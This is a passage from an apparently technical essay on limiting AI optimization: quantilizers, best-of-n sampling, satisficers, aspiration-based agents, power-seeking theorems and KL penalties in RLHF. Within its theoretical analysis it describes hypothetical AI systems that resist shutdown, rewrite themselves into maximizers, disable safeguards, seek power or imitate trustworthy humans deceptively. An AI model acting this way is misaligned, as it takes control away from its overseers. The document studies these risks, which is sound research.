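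In all three tasks, the maximizer got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, however, the quantilizers scored somewhat lower than plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. Carey says in the abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper. The comparison with imitation matters more to a designer who distrusts the proxy, because copying the demonstrators is always an option.

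The theory predicts a different order. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks in which the implicit reward has an upper limit, since trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. Hopper has no such limit, but quantilizing worked best there, probably because people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so ranking by lean selected better demonstrations.

In Video Pinball, proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell. This suggests that the clones failed to reproduce the better games, so the test is weak evidence about true quantilizers. Carey points out that the theorems apply to exact sampling from the top fraction, while these systems learned to approximate a limited set of demonstrations. The shortage of demonstrations gets worse as q shrinks. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little to train a network on.

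### A quantilizer for sequences of decisions

A system that quantilizes each step of a long task separately can drift far from trusted behaviour, because the factors of 1/q multiply. One extension of the theory avoids this by comparing how much time two policies spend in each state. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state.

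A reference policy σ takes the place of the base distribution. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, usually with later steps counting for less. Each state has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The designers assume only that the penalty averages at most η under the reference policy. The policy with the best guarantee is the one that maximizes

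E[R] − η · exp( D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_σ) ),

where E[R] is the average reward over the states that π visits, and

D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_σ) = ln max_s ( Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s) )

is the maximum log density ratio. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the system pays η times the largest density ratio in any state.

For example, suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 20% there. In the worst case, the whole unknown penalty falls on that state. The penalty there could then be as large as 100η while still averaging η under the reference policy, and it would average 20η under the new policy. For a single decision, the formula reduces to expected proxy reward minus k/q, with η in place of k.

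As in ordinary optimization, the best policy needs to depend only on the current state and time, or on the state alone if the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor. Unlike a maximizer's policy, it usually has to choose actions at random. A computer can find it in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. However, simply sampling from the top fraction no longer works, because policies cannot produce every distribution over states.

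The guarantee also assumes that total harm is a sum of penalties for individual states. This assumption fails when the harm comes from a pattern of actions, unless each state includes enough history to identify the pattern. The designers also need a complete model of the environment, and realistic environments usually have far too many states to list.

### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used a kind of quantilizing that needs no human demonstrations. They studied agents that may observe false rewards. In one example, shower water makes a household robot's reward sensor malfunction and show the maximum reading, so a maximizer would stay in the shower.

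Their quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then picks uniformly at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The base distribution is therefore uniform over states, and the cut-off is a reward value instead of a fraction of that distribution.

The guarantee applies when rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most m of the N states are corrupt, and the agent can reach any state and remain in it. It also requires high rewards to be common. For any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of δ or more. At least (1 − δ)N states then clear the threshold, and no more than m of them are corrupt. The agent therefore gets a true reward of at least δ with probability at least 1 − m/((1 − δ)N). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), and with it the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

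1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent's shortfall can be close to the maximum, because false rewards lead it to the corrupt states.

Adding random actions to an ordinary agent does not give the same protection. If all but one of the available actions lead to the corrupt state, most random actions lead there too. The quantilizing agent does better because it randomizes over destinations rather than actions.

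Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01 to 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold.

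With only one goal tile, the quantilizers averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. The lowest figure came from the strictest threshold, δ = 0.8, which only the goal tile and the corrupt tile could pass. An even choice between the two would have given about 0.45, so the agent probably did not choose evenly. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes one random choice and keeps to it.

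Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by staying in one state. For other tasks, sampling among high-scoring policies may not be enough, because many of them could be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent that samples among policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states. They consider it impractical because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

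### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, an online reference entry, calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But language model developers already use a close approximation called best-of-n sampling. The system draws n independent outputs from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one. It doesn't need a list of all possible outputs or their probabilities.

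Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each result. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs tie, the chance of returning y is therefore

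F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

This is at most n · (F(y) − F⁻(y)), and the difference in brackets is the base probability of y. The density ratio is therefore at most n. Taylor's argument then applies with n in place of 1/q, so best-of-n multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most n.

In the trading example with n = 10, the system returns plan E whenever at least one of the ten draws is E. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%. It returns D about 39% of the time, C about 49% and B about 11%. The expected true utility is about 2.26, a little less than the exact quantilizer's 2.46, because best-of-n has no sharp cut-off. Sometimes all ten draws are mediocre, and the system returns plan B, which the quantilizer would never choose. With n = 100, the expected true utility is about −5.9.

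Best-of-n also limits the KL divergence from the base distribution, and a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose that outputs are so numerous that each is very rare, and let u be the fraction of base outputs that the winner beats. The probability density of u is n · uⁿ⁻¹, whereas for a single base sample it is 1. The average of ln u under the first density is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

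For n = 10 this is about 1.40 nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true KL cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the trading example, the true KL for n = 10 is about 1.30.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound in a second way that also covers infinite sets of outputs and, under some conditions, rewards with ties. The proof starts from the winner's rank, whose distribution is the same for every task. Converting ranks into outputs can only lose information, and losing information can't increase a KL divergence. The bound is exact when no information is lost, for example when the reward varies continuously and no two outputs have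 the same reward. The formula should therefore be nearly exact for long replies, which are individually improbable, and may be far too high for one-word answers.

### How much selection is worth

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses building a quantilizer by taking the best of about 1/q samples from a model trained on human text. The post objects that this takes a lot of computation for little improvement. The amount of selection is only log₂(1/q) bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of samples. A thousand samples give about ten bits, and a million give about twenty. The post argues that developers would probably get more capability by using the same computation on a larger model.

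How strong this objection is depends on how often the base distribution already succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the proxy scores correct solutions highest, the best of 100 samples is correct about 63% of the time. If the model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the system needs around a billion samples for the same odds. Quantilizing can therefore make rare good behaviour common, but it can't produce results far beyond what the base distribution produces.

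In practice, small amounts of selection have been useful. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n matched or beat more elaborate methods, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, on the gain in quality for a given KL. They find that fewer than 1,000 samples give a very good trade-off.

Developers can also train a model to imitate the highest-scoring samples, as Meta did for Llama 2, so that they don't have to draw n samples for every response. But this model only approximates best-of-n. It may give some outputs far more than n times their base probability, so the bound on expected harm no longer applies automatically.

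Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a limit on the length of its output. If a fixed, numbered list of samples from the base distribution is a few times 1/q entries long, it almost certainly contains one from the top fraction q, and stating that sample's number takes only about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximizer allowed to output that many bits could pick this sample or a better one, so it would do at least as well as the quantilizer. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the quantilizer also does roughly as well as the maximizer. A critic who made this argument considered quantilizers a failure, because researchers at MIRI had already found limits on an AI's outputs unsatisfactory as a safety measure.

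The conclusion to draw from this equivalence depends on the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 and a base distribution of human actions resembles a superintelligence that can send only two bits, which select one of four things a person might do. Two bits could do much more damage if they selected among arbitrary computer programs. The comparison also suggests that a powerful search process might cause harm while it is still looking for an action, for instance by interfering with the hardware it runs on. The cost bound doesn't cover this risk because it applies only to the action the system finally takes.

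### When trusted behaviour includes dangerous actions

The base distribution therefore has to be safe, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where such trusted distributions would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good. As q shrinks, the selected samples may come from increasingly unusual authors, possibly including a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and extremely capable human. A commenter on the post thought this danger mattered more than the statistical trade-off between safety and selection, and pointed out that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the model it samples from.

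A very accurate model of a single person raises a different problem. If the model can predict with near certainty what that person will do, it assigns almost all of the base probability to one action, and the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from. Designers could get more variety by pooling the behaviour of many people, but they would then have to trust all of them.

Whether a quantilizer would hand its task over to a maximizer also depends on its base distribution. Building a maximizer is an effective way to get a high score, but MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid doing so if its base distribution makes that action bizarre. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be correct, because the only protection is how rarely the trusted people would build a maximizer.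 If they would do it once in 10,000 decisions and it scored better than anything else, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would do it 10% of the time.

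## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold, whereas a quantilizer samples from a fixed share of trusted behaviour, whatever the scores in that share. The economist Herbert Simon used the word in the 1950s for people and other organisms that settle for an adequate option because finding the best one would take too much time and information. Alignment researchers hoped that settling for an adequate option might also make a powerful system safer, since a system that only needs to make ten paperclips has no obvious reason to use up the planet's resources making more.

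### Three designs and a missing rule

The term "satisficing" covers at least three designs. The simplest goes through the options and takes the first whose proxy reward clears a threshold. The second maximizes a capped utility, which rises with reward up to the threshold and then stays flat. The third aims for a set expected reward, so overshooting the target is as much a failure as falling short.

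None of these designs matches a distribution, because each separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones without giving probabilities for choosing among the acceptable ones. With a threshold of 3, plans C, D and E of the five trading plans pass. Each has a capped utility of 3, so a system that maximizes capped utility could choose either an ordinary trade or crashing the market. Which one it chooses depends on the rule the designers add to break the tie.

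| Rule for choosing among C, D and E | Probability of E | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the base distribution | 0.005 | 2.73 |
| Uniformly at random | 0.333 | −31 |
| A search that meets E first | 1 | −100 |

Choosing among the acceptable plans in proportion to the base distribution gives exactly the quantilizer with q = 0.2, because the traders pick C, D or E 20% of the time. A system can do this by drawing plans from the traders one at a time until one clears the threshold, which takes five draws on average. A search that tries the most profitable plans first also stops at the first acceptable one, but it always picks E.

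The third design has the same gap. Always choosing plan C gives an expected reward of exactly 3. Choosing A with probability 7/9 and E with probability 2/9 gives the same expected reward, but its expected true utility is about −21.

Setting a threshold also gives up direct control of q. At a threshold of 4, only D and E pass, and sampling them in their base proportions is the same as quantilizing with q = 0.05. At a threshold of 5, only E passes, so every rule picks it and gets −100. The quantilizer's limit on hidden cost still applies, but the limit is now 1,000 times the traders' own hidden cost. A threshold therefore protects people only if the trusted policy meets it fairly often.

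### A cap leaves certainty to maximize

A system with a capped utility is still a maximizer, and when outcomes are uncertain it can always try to make success more certain. Suppose its utility is capped at ten paperclips, and it believes there is a 99.9% chance that it has made ten and a 0.1% chance that it has made none. Its expected utility is 9.99. If a recount could raise its confidence to 99.99%, its expected utility would rise to 9.999, so it recounts. It then looks for other ways to become more certain.

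Counting the paperclips is harmless, but by the same reasoning the system has grounds to guard them against anyone who might take them, or to prevent people from switching it off before it has finished. The designers could penalise the system for using effort and resources, but they would have to set the penalty correctly, and an error in it would be another flaw in the proxy.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target, with no cap on utility itself. If the target is nine paperclips, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, instead of counting them endlessly to become more certain. But a commenter pointed out that it would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that maximized a capped utility would reject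 this gamble because it would almost certainly produce nothing.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong's main argument was that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximizer. If U is the utility in question, then in general

E(U, if an agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U).

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes one with lower expected utility. Any strategy that would get the satisficer to its target should therefore work at least as well for a maximizer. If the strategy is complicated and becoming a maximizer is simple, the satisficer can reach its target more easily by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have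 found a very good way to rule out this rewriting.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected total is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

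This example depends on her target being the highest expected total that any strategy can achieve. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. It also depends on her making each decision separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to show that a satisficer of that kind already behaves like a maximizer. Another commenter replied that it does so only when the target leaves no choice. When several strategies reach the target, its usual rule for choosing among them still applies.

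The general argument has a similar limit. It assumes that the new maximizer would have the same abilities and beliefs as the satisficer, and Armstrong excluded cases where other agents punish maximizers. Even under these conditions, the inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. If its current plan already meets the target, it has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that a satisficer meets the target immediately by rewriting itself as a maximizer, but might not meet it by remaining a satisficer.

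Whether a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximizer therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the easiest one, it may well do so, as Armstrong feared. If it samples acceptable plans in proportion to how often trusted people would choose them, it is a quantilizer, and would rewrite itself only if those people sometimes would. Forbidding self-modification would not be enough, because a satisficer could also build a separate maximizer to gather resources for it, and that machine might keep running long after the satisficer had met its goal.

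Armstrong also tried to design an agent that would stay satisfied, by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the target again. Such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because new information could then no longer lower its expected utility.

### Passing an aspiration down a decision tree

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have developed the third design, which aims for a set expected value that they call an aspiration. The quantity it measures could be, for example, the global temperature or the number of apples in a kitchen, and the system does not treat it as something to increase.

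In one example, a robot butler aims to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time on two days out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Before acting, the system calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples for each action: 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for the bus, and exactly 0 for staying at home.

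It then gives each action its own aspiration, the value closest to 2.5 that the action can achieve. This is 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying at home. Next it picks two candidate actions, one with an aspiration of at most 2.5 and one with an aspiration of at least 2.5, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5 apples. If the candidates are staying at home and walking, it walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home.

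If the butler takes the bus, it has to set a new aspiration for each possible outcome. The value 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the butler aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It does this by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If the bus is late, it aims for the only achievable value, zero. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. Repeating these steps until the episode ends always gives the right expected total, as long as the original aspiration is achievable and the system's model of the world is correct.

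*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The aspiration becomes a region of acceptable totals. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. For d quantities, the system first finds d + 1 reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a simplex (a triangle when d = 2). At each step, it shifts the acceptable region, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit inside the corresponding simplex for the next action or state.

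The computation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states and polynomially with the number of quantities. A system that instead listed every complete policy and picked one that was good enough would soon have too many to consider. However, the guarantee covers only environments with finitely many states, where the system can fully observe each state and never returns to one it has left.

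Dima and colleagues also compare their design with active inference, in which an agent aims for a particular probability distribution over its observations. An aspiration specifies only averages, so a system can meet it in many ways, some of them terrible. They give the example of a system that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet this aspiration by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set to produce the required average.

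### Choosing among the plans that remain

Many policies can meet an aspiration, so the system can be selective. The designers use separate safety criteria to pick the candidate actions.

Their first attempts show how hard it is to write good criteria. In one toy problem, an agent has to collect 14 apples in a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Two criteria were meant to discourage extreme actions, but under each one the agent harvested the maximum on two days. The first favoured actions that kept the aspiration near the middle of the achievable range, and the agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rested. The second penalized large harvests directly, and the agent did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and then had to harvest six on each of the last two.

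The designers blamed the criteria for covering only the next step and have proposed longer-term ones, such as how different the world will be at the end of the task and how much disorder the agent could cause along the way. They also warn that any combined safety score may leave something out, and a system that strictly minimized it would again be optimizing a flawed proxy. They suggest keeping some randomness in the choice.

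Using aspirations therefore moves much of the alignment problem from the reward to the safety criteria. This could still be an improvement if the same general criteria work for many tasks. The mathematical guarantee covers meeting the aspiration but not doing so safely.

### Do satisficers seek power?

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that stopping at good enough does not remove a system's tendency to seek power, which roughly means the ability to reach many different outcomes. Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that, for most reward functions in certain environments, the optimal policy keeps its options open and avoids being shut down. The 2022 paper extends this result to many agents that do not maximize.

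In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die immediately or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible arrangements. A maximizer dies in the two arrangements where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that chooses uniformly at random among all outcomes above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in the two arrangements where death is worth 0. In the other four, it is equally likely to choose death or one of the fruits. Averaged over all six, both agents survive two-thirds of the time.

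Their general theorem counts arrangements in the same way. If the outcomes that require power contain n copies of the outcomes that do not require it, then at least n times as many arrangements favour the first group as favour the second. The result holds for satisficers of this kind, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

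The theorem is about choosing outcomes, not individual movements. An agent that pressed buttons at random in Pac-Man would soon die, but one that picked a final state at random and then found a way to reach it would usually have to survive first. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent also chose its destinations at random, which helped it avoid corrupted rewards. In a richer environment, choosing destinations this way could lead an agent to gather resources or resist shutdown, if most destinations required it.

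The aspiration designers replied that they do not recommend plain satisficers or quantilizers, and that the argument seemed to assume a uniform random choice, which their systems don't make. They also said they had not found a formal proof of the claim about all rules based on expected utility. The 2022 paper does contain such a proof, and the proof does not require a uniform choice. A better defence is that the designers' safety criteria can use information other than expected utility, such as how much control a plan gives the system, and the theorem does not cover rules that use such information.

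The theorem also does not cover a quantilizer based on human behaviour, because the base probabilities come from what people do and do not change when someone rearranges the utilities. In the trading example, it applies to the satisficer that chooses uniformly among C, D and E, but not to the one that follows the traders' proportions. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on a threshold alone, but it gives little reason to reject a threshold combined with a trusted distribution.

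In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that counting arrangements of utilities tells us much about any real agent, because an agent acts on the utilities it has, not on rearrangements of them. To predict its behaviour from such a count, we would need to know that training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. Thorstad concentrates on the earlier theorem about optimal policies but expects many of the objections to apply to its successors.

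Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there. Either designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Thorstad adds that wanting more options is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. These objections weaken the prediction that satisficers will be dangerous, but they give no reason to think that a threshold makes them safe.

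### Risk aversion is still maximization

Risk aversion can look like satisficing because a risk-averse agent often prefers a modest, reliable gain to a gamble on a huge one. But the agent still maximizes expected utility. Each additional gain adds less utility than the one before.

For example, suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its proxy reward. Plan D always yields a reward of 4, which gives 2 units of utility. Plan E yields 10, which gives about 3.16 units, but it might fail and yield nothing. The agent prefers D unless E has more than about a 63% chance of success, whereas a risk-neutral agent would switch to E at 40%. If E is certain to work, as in the original table, any agent whose utility keeps rising with reward chooses it, including these two.

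Some researchers hope to use risk aversion to make deals with AI systems, which might accept a guaranteed payment instead of attempting a rebellion that could fail. Forethought, a research organisation, acknowledges that this reasoning may not hold for systems powerful enough to be almost certain of winning, but thinks it probably holds for earlier, weaker ones. The protection depends on keeping the chance of failure high, but a risk-averse agent has a reason to reduce that chance, for instance by disabling safeguards that might stop plan E.

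## The KL penalty read as Bayesian inference

Satisficers and exact quantilizers are mostly theoretical, but developers routinely fine-tune language models with a KL penalty, usually as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better response in each of many pairs. The developers train a reward model to give the chosen responses higher scores, then train the language model to write responses that score well. If they maximized the score alone, the language model could exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they therefore typically subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which serves as the base distribution. The reference model has often already learned from demonstrations, rather than only being pretrained.

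The reward usually comes once, at the end of a response, while the penalty applies to every token. The penalty for each token is β times its log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the base model, with β multiplying the whole difference. Over a whole response, these differences add up to the log ratio of the response's probabilities under the two models.

### The objective and its optimum

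Write b(x) for the base probability of a response x, π(x) for its probability under the policy and r(x) for its proxy reward. Training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ b).

The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so moving one nat further from the base distribution improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than β points.

A few lines of algebra give the best policy. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one sum:

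J(π) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β ln( π(x) / b(x) ) ].

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / ( b(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ).

The inner denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define the target distribution as

p*(x) = b(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Replacing the denominator with Z · p*(x) and taking out the constant gives

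J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ p*).

The policy affects only the last term, which is smallest when π equals the target p*. The target is therefore optimal, and any other policy scores lower by β times its reverse KL to the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the result in this form. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues used an equivalent proof to argue that KL-penalized training is a kind of distribution matching. The objective penalizes the KL divergence from the policy to the base distribution, but maximizing it minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to the target.

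The five trading plans provide a check. At β = 1, Z is about 31.3, so the highest possible value of J is ln 31.3, or 3.44. Always choosing plan E scores 10 points with a penalty of 6.91, so J is 3.09. Copying the traders scores 1.76 with no penalty, so J is 1.76. The target scores 7.86 with a penalty of 4.41, and J reaches its maximum of 3.44.

### The base model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results. The target has the same form, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

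The derivation sets β to 1 and assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(x)) can be a probability. Suppose r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. A text that is 90% likely to be inoffensive then has its probability under the base model multiplied by 0.9, and one that is 1% likely has it multiplied by 0.01. After rescaling, the target is the distribution of texts the base model would write, given that they are inoffensive. The restriction on rewards matters little, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the target unchanged.

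Calculating the target exactly would mean summing over every possible text. Statisticians often handle this problem with variational inference, in which they search a manageable family of distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior (the updated distribution). KL-penalized training does the same, searching the distributions that the network can represent.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use this reading to separate choosing a target from choosing how to approximate it, two decisions that RLHF combines. A system can fail because the target is bad or because training doesn't reach it, and these failures need different remedies.

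"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate. Generative distributional control gets results comparable to RLHF's by minimizing forward KL to a target distribution, which is not equivalent to maximizing a reward.

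The Bayesian reading explains well why fine-tuned models stay fluent and varied, which is what it was meant to explain. It explains little about safety when the reward is a bad proxy. It also overstates the benefit of distribution matching, because when β is very small, the target distribution itself puts nearly all its probability on a single output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully.

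Another objection is that variety often has no value. Someone who asks for a translation wants the best one, and a designer who wants variety could reward it directly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain a model is, and that a model's most likely output is often poor.

They admit that their account does not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the base model during RLHF. The target formula partly explains this. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and creates a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL). However, this result applies to perfectly trained policies with different values of β, and a policy in the middle of training may not be one of them.

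### The five plans under a KL penalty

The table shows what a perfectly trained policy would do in the trading example.

| β | Probability of plan E | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the traders | 0.1% | 1.76 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.85 | 1.60 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 2.62 | −3.16 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 70.4% | 7.86 | −69.58 | 4.41 |
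| 0.5 | 99.95% | 10.00 | −99.95 | 6.90 |

No value of β gives higher true utility than copying the traders, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.2 raised it to 2.73. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each of plans C, D and E by five. The exponential raises E's probability by a much larger factor than C's or D's, because E's reward is so much larger. Even a slight tilt therefore loses more true utility through plan E than it gains through C and D.

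The change is also abrupt. Halving β from 2 to 1 takes plan E from an occasional accident to the usual choice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the condition for two outputs to be equally likely under the target:

r(y) − r(x) = β · ( ln b(x) − ln b(y) ).

Plan E scores 9 points more than plan A, but the traders choose E only 1/500 as often. The two plans are equally likely at β = 9 / ln 500, or about 1.45. When β is below about 1.4, E is the most likely plan.

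In his thesis, Korbak argues that a base model trained on human text is a useful safety constraint because designers can never be sure that their reward is right. Staying close to human text could prevent a system from acting in ways that people would find unthinkable. But with a KL penalty, an output that is a thousand times rarer than another in the base distribution needs only 6.9β more points of reward to become equally likely under the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, overestimating its reward by 0.7 points would be enough.

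The same sensitivity helps when the proxy is right. Suppose plan E has a true utility of 10, perhaps because it is a brilliant trade that people rarely notice. The policy with β = 1 then has an expected utility of about 7.86. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected utility of only 3.56, because it can't choose E more than 1% of the time, however good E is.

The size of an error also affects the two methods differently. If plan E still has a true utility of −100 but a proxy score of 5 instead of 10, the ranking of the plans stays the same, and so does the quantilizer's true utility of 2.46. At β = 1, the KL-penalized policy chooses E only 1.6% of the time, and its true utility rises from about −70 to 1.14. A KL penalty can therefore limit the harm from small errors on rare outputs, but this protection quickly fails as the errors grow.

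### In what sense is a reward evidence?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, evidence is an observation, and its likelihood comes from a model of how the world produces such observations. In the trading example, the designers have chosen to treat 9 points of profit as if it were an observation exp(9), or about 8,100, times more probable under plan E than under plan A, though nobody has made such an observation.

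The strength even depends on the unit used to record profits. If the designers used a unit half as large, every reward would double, which has the same effect as halving β. A policy designed for β = 2 would then choose plan E 70% of the time instead of 5.3%, although the market had not changed.

Reward models trained on comparisons have a more meaningful scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption, a response that scores one point higher than another wins the comparison with odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. At β = 1, the target multiplies the base odds of the two responses by those odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the base odds by the tenth power of those odds, which turns a mild preference into a near certainty, as though ten independent comparisons had all gone the same way.

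Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues describe β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning", and Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on such settings. Hubinger and colleagues write that without a KL penalty, the Bayesian update is infinite, as if the reward were absolute truth.

The Bayesian reading remains useful when the reward is a log probability, as in the example of inoffensive text. For other rewards, it correctly describes the form of the target distribution but gives no independent reason to want that distribution.

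### Errors in the reward become errors in the target

If the reward model overrates a response by e points, the target multiplies that response's odds by exp(e/β). With a correct reward, the β = 1 policy would almost never choose plan E and would have an expected true utility of about 2.76. The bad result in the table comes entirely from the proxy, and perfect Bayesian inference does not correct it.

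The designers could build doubt about the proxy into the likelihood, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that E's score is right and a 50% chance that E is a disaster whose likelihood should be zero. Averaging the two halves E's likelihood, but at β = 1 its probability falls only from 70% to 54%. They would need to be about 99% sure that E was a disaster to bring its probability down to 2%. There may also be no single correct reward. In two studies that Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite, the people who compared responses agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

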